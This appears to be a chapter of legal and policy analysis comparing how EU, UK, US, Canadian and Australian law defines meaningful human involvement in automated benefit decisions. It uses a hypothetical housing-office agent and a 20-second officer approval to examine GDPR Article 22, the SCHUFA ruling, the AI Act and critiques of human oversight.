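The tenant who missed the deadline while caring for her dying parent could win her appeal on the ground that the refusal was unreasonable. In some countries, she could also challenge it on the ground that no person had really made it. Her chances on that second ground would depend on how much human involvement the law requires. Some rules require only a person's name on the decision. Others require someone who is able to intervene, and the strictest require someone who has weighed the case.

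Suppose another tenant applies late, and her file contains a hospital letter that explains the delay. The housing office's agent proposes a refusal. An officer reads the agent's two-line summary, does not open the letter, and clicks "approve" after 20 seconds. The officer is trained and has the power to change the result.

| Rule | What it asks of a person | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
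| EU data protection law, Article 22 | To have weighed the case, as regulators read it; otherwise the decision counts as automated and needs special authority | In force, with changes under negotiation |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | To be able to understand, override and stop the system | Applies to benefit systems from 2 December 2027 |
| UK data protection law, Articles 22A–22D | To have been meaningfully involved; otherwise to be available if the tenant asks | Fully in force since 5 February 2026 |
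| US memo on federal agencies' use of AI | To oversee the system and be able to intervene, as far as suits the use | Issued in April 2025 |
| Canadian federal directive | To make the final decision, but only where the likely impact is high | In force since 2019, with later amendments |
| Australian case law (*Pintarich*) | To have reached a conclusion, unless a statute treats the computer's output as a decision | Decided in 2018 |

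### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a benefit has legal effects. If the officer's 20 seconds count as human involvement, the refusal is not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply.

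The article does not define how much involvement is enough. EU regulators' guidelines, quoted in the law firm Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), require it to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The regulators also expect that person to consider all the relevant data. The officer had the authority but never saw the hospital letter, so her involvement would probably fail this test.

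Guidelines do not bind courts, and an Austrian court took a broader view in September 2025, in a case about software that scores jobseekers. According to Shoosmiths, the court pointed to controls such as training advisers to assess people independently, keeping records and discussing results with the person concerned. Several of these describe how an organisation works in general, so an office with good training and a good manual could cite them even if its officer had skipped the letter in this case.

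A decision can also count as automated before it reaches the person who signs it. The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that its business partners made the actual decisions.

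The Court disagreed. It held that Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. The other two conditions were met because a computer had produced the score and a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". If only the bank's refusal counted, credit agencies could avoid Article 22 by calling their scores preparatory. OQ would also have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because banks generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

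As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the ruling rests on a factual finding about how heavily lenders relied on the score. The judges did not ask how carefully bank staff read loan applications. If a court applied the same reasoning to the housing office, the agent's proposal could count as the decision whenever officers approve nearly all of its refusals, even if they spend 20 minutes on each. Joan never overrides her agent because it never makes a mistake, but her review would then carry no more legal weight than that of a colleague who approves everything unread.

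But the judgment concerned three parties, and it aimed to close a gap that arose because the bank that used the score was not the company that knew how it worked. A benefits office runs its own agent and can be asked to explain the result, so a court has less reason to disregard the officer's role in the decision.

If the refusal does count as automated, it is unlawful unless an exception applies. For a benefits office, the relevant exception is a national law that authorises such decisions and protects the people affected. The Court said this protection must include at least the right to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the decision. Under such a law, an agent could refuse claims alone, and a person would have to step in only if the tenant asked.

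National laws differ on when a decision may be fully automated. Covilla's *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion* (2024) explains that Germany's Administrative Procedures Act allows it only if a statute authorises it and the decision involves no discretion or margin of assessment. A late claim that depends on "good cause" would not qualify. A separate rule for German social benefits allows full automation unless something about the case calls for an official. Spain's statute on automated administrative action does not mention discretion, and Covilla concludes that automated systems may make discretionary decisions there.

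The EU may also change Article 22 itself. The European Commission proposed new wording in November 2025 as part of a wider revision of the GDPR. Member states agreed their position on the revision on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the EU institutions will negotiate with each other next.

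### The power to intervene under the EU AI Act

The AI Act applies whether or not a decision is solely automated. It classes systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for benefits as high-risk. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*, as amended in July 2026). These people must be "enabled" to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely.

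The officer could have done all of this but did none of it. The agent could therefore comply with Article 14 even though nobody weighed the tenant's case. Another article requires the agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the manager's targets left the officer only 20 seconds, the tenant could argue that the officer lacked support.

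Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. An agency may not act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for policing, migration and asylum. EU lawmakers evidently knew how to require that people actually check a system's output, but they did not require this for benefits.

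Suppliers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on suppliers and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A supplier can put a warning on the screen but does not control how many claims an officer must review in a day. Warnings also did little in the experiments on officials described earlier.

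Benefits offices do not have to comply with the high-risk rules yet. The amendments that postponed these rules took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems of this kind. The rules were postponed partly because the technical standards were late, and most were still unfinished in October.

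### The UK's new test

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". A minister can decide by regulation, with Parliament's approval, whether a particular kind of involvement counts as meaningful.

In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), its draft guidance on automated decision-making, the Information Commissioner's Office says a reviewer should assess every decision before it takes effect, at a point where she can affect it. She should be able to influence the outcome, have the authority to change it, understand the system and its limits, and take into account the data and factors behind the decision. Spot checks are not enough, and neither is having designed the system or entered the data.

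The officer had the training and authority but did not consider the letter, so the refusal would probably count as solely automated. The guidance sets no minimum time. If the agent had refused the claim because the tenant owned the flat, and the land registry entry had been on the screen, 20 seconds might have been enough.

The same Act has a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process includes no opportunity for a person "to accept, reject or influence the decision". Under that test, the officer's decision would not count as entirely automated, because she had the opportunity even though she did not use it.

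Failing the main test no longer makes most decisions unlawful. The office must tell the tenant about the automated decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for automated decisions based even partly on sensitive information such as health data. These decisions need either the person's explicit consent, or a legal or contractual basis together with a substantial public interest.

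The agent could therefore refuse a claim fairly freely on the basis of payslips and a tenancy agreement, but the stricter limits would apply if it relied on a hospital letter. If the agent never opened the letter, the office could argue that the decision was not based on health data. The tenant would then lose the stronger protection because the agent had not read her letter, which was the mistake she was complaining about.

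Shoosmiths notes that public bodies used to have a reason to involve a person in decisions, since this kept them outside Article 22, and that the new Act largely removes that reason. The housing office could drop the 20-second approval and offer a review on request, which would leave tenants to find the mistakes. An office that keeps the approval step is tempted to claim that its officers are meaningfully involved, because it then does not owe tenants the new safeguards. US agencies similarly have less to report when they say that AI is not the principal basis for a decision.

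The regulator's *ADM impact assessment* (ICO, 2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The ICO's guidance was still a draft in August, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The ICO must also produce a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account.

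### Federal agencies in the United States and Canada

An April 2025 memo from the US Office of Management and Budget directs federal agencies to ensure human oversight and intervention "suitable for high-impact use cases" and, where appropriate, a timely human review for people harmed by a decision. The memo does not require anyone to weigh each case, so an agency could argue that the 20-second approval was suitable oversight. It also does not govern the state agencies that decide SNAP claims.

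Some older constitutional rulings require more. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it stops someone's welfare payments, and that the decision-maker must give reasons and identify the evidence. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), it held that "the one who decides must hear". But when the same dispute returned in 1941, the Court said that judges should not probe an official's mental processes. A claimant may therefore be entitled to have a person consider her case but struggle to prove that this didn't happen. A log showing an approval after 20 seconds would help her, though courts usually require strong evidence of misconduct before they allow questions about an official's reasoning.

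Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sorts federal systems into four levels by their likely impact. A system may decide without a person's direct involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. A refusal whose effects the agency expects to be brief and easy to reverse could fall into the second level, where it would not need the officer. At the third level, her click would formally be the final decision, but the directive does not define how much thought she must give it.

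### A letter that was not a decision

Australia's courts have faced the more basic question of whether an automated letter is a decision at all. In 2014 the tax office wrote to a man named Pintarich, who owed tax and interest, and offered to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000. The letter described this sum as including the interest. An officer had entered some details into a template, and the computer had produced the text. Pintarich paid, but the tax office later demanded more interest and said that nobody had decided to waive it.

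In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court sided with the tax office, holding that a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. No officer had reached the conclusion communicated to Pintarich. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, dissented. He thought automated systems were making it outdated to assume that decisions come from human mental processes, and that an agency should not be able to disown what it had presented as a decision because of what an official had or had not thought.

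The High Court refused permission to appeal, so the majority's view stands. The housing officer would probably meet the majority's test, because she did reach a conclusion, however little she knew. If the agent had sent the refusal without her, there might legally be no decision. An agency could then disown a generous award, and a tenant who was refused might not know whether there was a decision to appeal.

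Many Australian statutes, including social security law, avoid this problem by treating a computer's output as a senior official's decision. The tenant then has a decision to challenge, but the official does not have to know anything about her case. The government began consulting on a general legal framework for automated decisions in November 2024, but there was still no such law in March 2026.

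### Should the law rely on human oversight?

Most of these rules assume that people can do the oversight they are assigned. Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and argues that people cannot do it reliably, because they follow bad advice and override good advice, as many participants in the experiments described earlier did. The policies still treat oversight as a protection, so they lend legitimacy to flawed systems. An agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing to the officer who oversees it, and that officer can be blamed when something goes wrong.

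Green argues that requiring "meaningful" oversight does not solve this, because it does not give the officer an ability she lacks. Green would instead require an agency to show, before adopting a tool, that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all and that evidence supports the kind of oversight it plans. The proposal would then go through democratic review and approval. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a forum post, recommends this approach as an improvement on the EU's.

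Under Green's proposal, the housing office would have to test its officers with planted errors before launch. If the officers caught only 5 in 100, the office could not present their review as a safeguard. It would have to give them more time, restrict the agent to simpler claims or give up the plan.

Green's premise is too strong as a general claim. Staff in Allegheny County noticed many of the faulty scores, and teams at another child protection agency made better decisions with a score than without one. These mixed results strengthen the case for testing, because an office cannot know in advance which result it will get. A better objection is that the proposal puts the whole burden of proof on the new tool, although the officers' unaided decisions never had to pass such a test. If those decisions are worse than the agent's, delaying the tool also harms tenants, so a fair test would measure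 both.

Some arguments for human decision-makers do not depend on accuracy. Crootof, Kaminski and Price point out in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a person in an automated process can have roles besides correcting errors, including protecting people's dignity, giving reasons and being accountable for the result. Even if the agent and the officers would get equally many late claims wrong, the woman who cared for her parent may still want her case to go to someone who understands what those weeks were like, can explain why they did not justify a late claim, and will answer for that judgement.

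Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, doubts that such interests justify a general right to a human decision, and suggests that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might serve people better. The officer who clicks after 20 seconds does not strengthen the case for a human decision, because she has not listened to the tenant, has no reasons of her own to give, and would be answering for a choice made mostly by others. Dignity is a much stronger argument for a conversation before a refusal than for a click on every award. Officers could make all 80 of the day's refusals themselves, but this would take nearly all their time. They also need not be the ones held answerable, since the manager who adopted the agent can be made to explain that choice.

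### Which of the agent's steps is the decision?

Most of these rules apply to decisions, but an agent does much of its work before anyone would say a decision has been made. The statutes do not separate the stages of that work the way Darapaneni and colleagues do.

Suppose the agent emails a tenant at an old address, asks for a payslip within seven days, gets no reply and proposes a refusal. An officer examines the file carefully, sees that the payslip is missing and correctly applies the rule, but the tenant loses her benefit because of an email that no person reviewed. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) warns that organisations that misidentify the decision can easily misjudge whether a person was involved at the right point, but it does not explain how to divide up a chain of actions like this one. The tenant could use the SCHUFA judgment to argue that a preparatory step is a decision if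 it largely determines the outcome. However, SCHUFA's scores led to refusals in almost all cases, whereas most of the agent's emails do no harm.

It is also unclear what a reviewer has to look at. Under the UK guidance, she should consider the data the decision was based on. In the case of the misread rent, the award is based on £560, and an officer who considers only that figure has arguably followed the guidance. Following it would reveal the mistake only if "data" also includes the tenancy agreement.

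Escalation raises a similar problem. If the agent settles 360 claims and passes 40 to officers, the 360 are solely automated under the UK draft, even if officers check a random 18 of them. The agent's choice of which claims to pass on determines whether a person sees a tenant's case. But that choice may not count as a decision about her, so she may have no right to challenge it.

The UK regulator also distinguishes between evaluating someone and applying a simple rule that a person has already set, such as a shop's rule on which payment cards it accepts. An agent is evaluating the tenant when it judges whether a hospital stay is good cause, but one that closes a claim on the eighth day may just be applying a rule, even if the agent itself chose the deadline two steps earlier.

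The AI Act avoids some of these difficulties because its oversight rules cover the whole time a system is in use. But it exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural task or prepare for someone else's assessment, unless they profile people. A supplier could sell the document reader, the earnings check and the letter writer as three products and argue that each was exempt. Canada's directive makes this harder because it also covers assessments that contribute to a decision.
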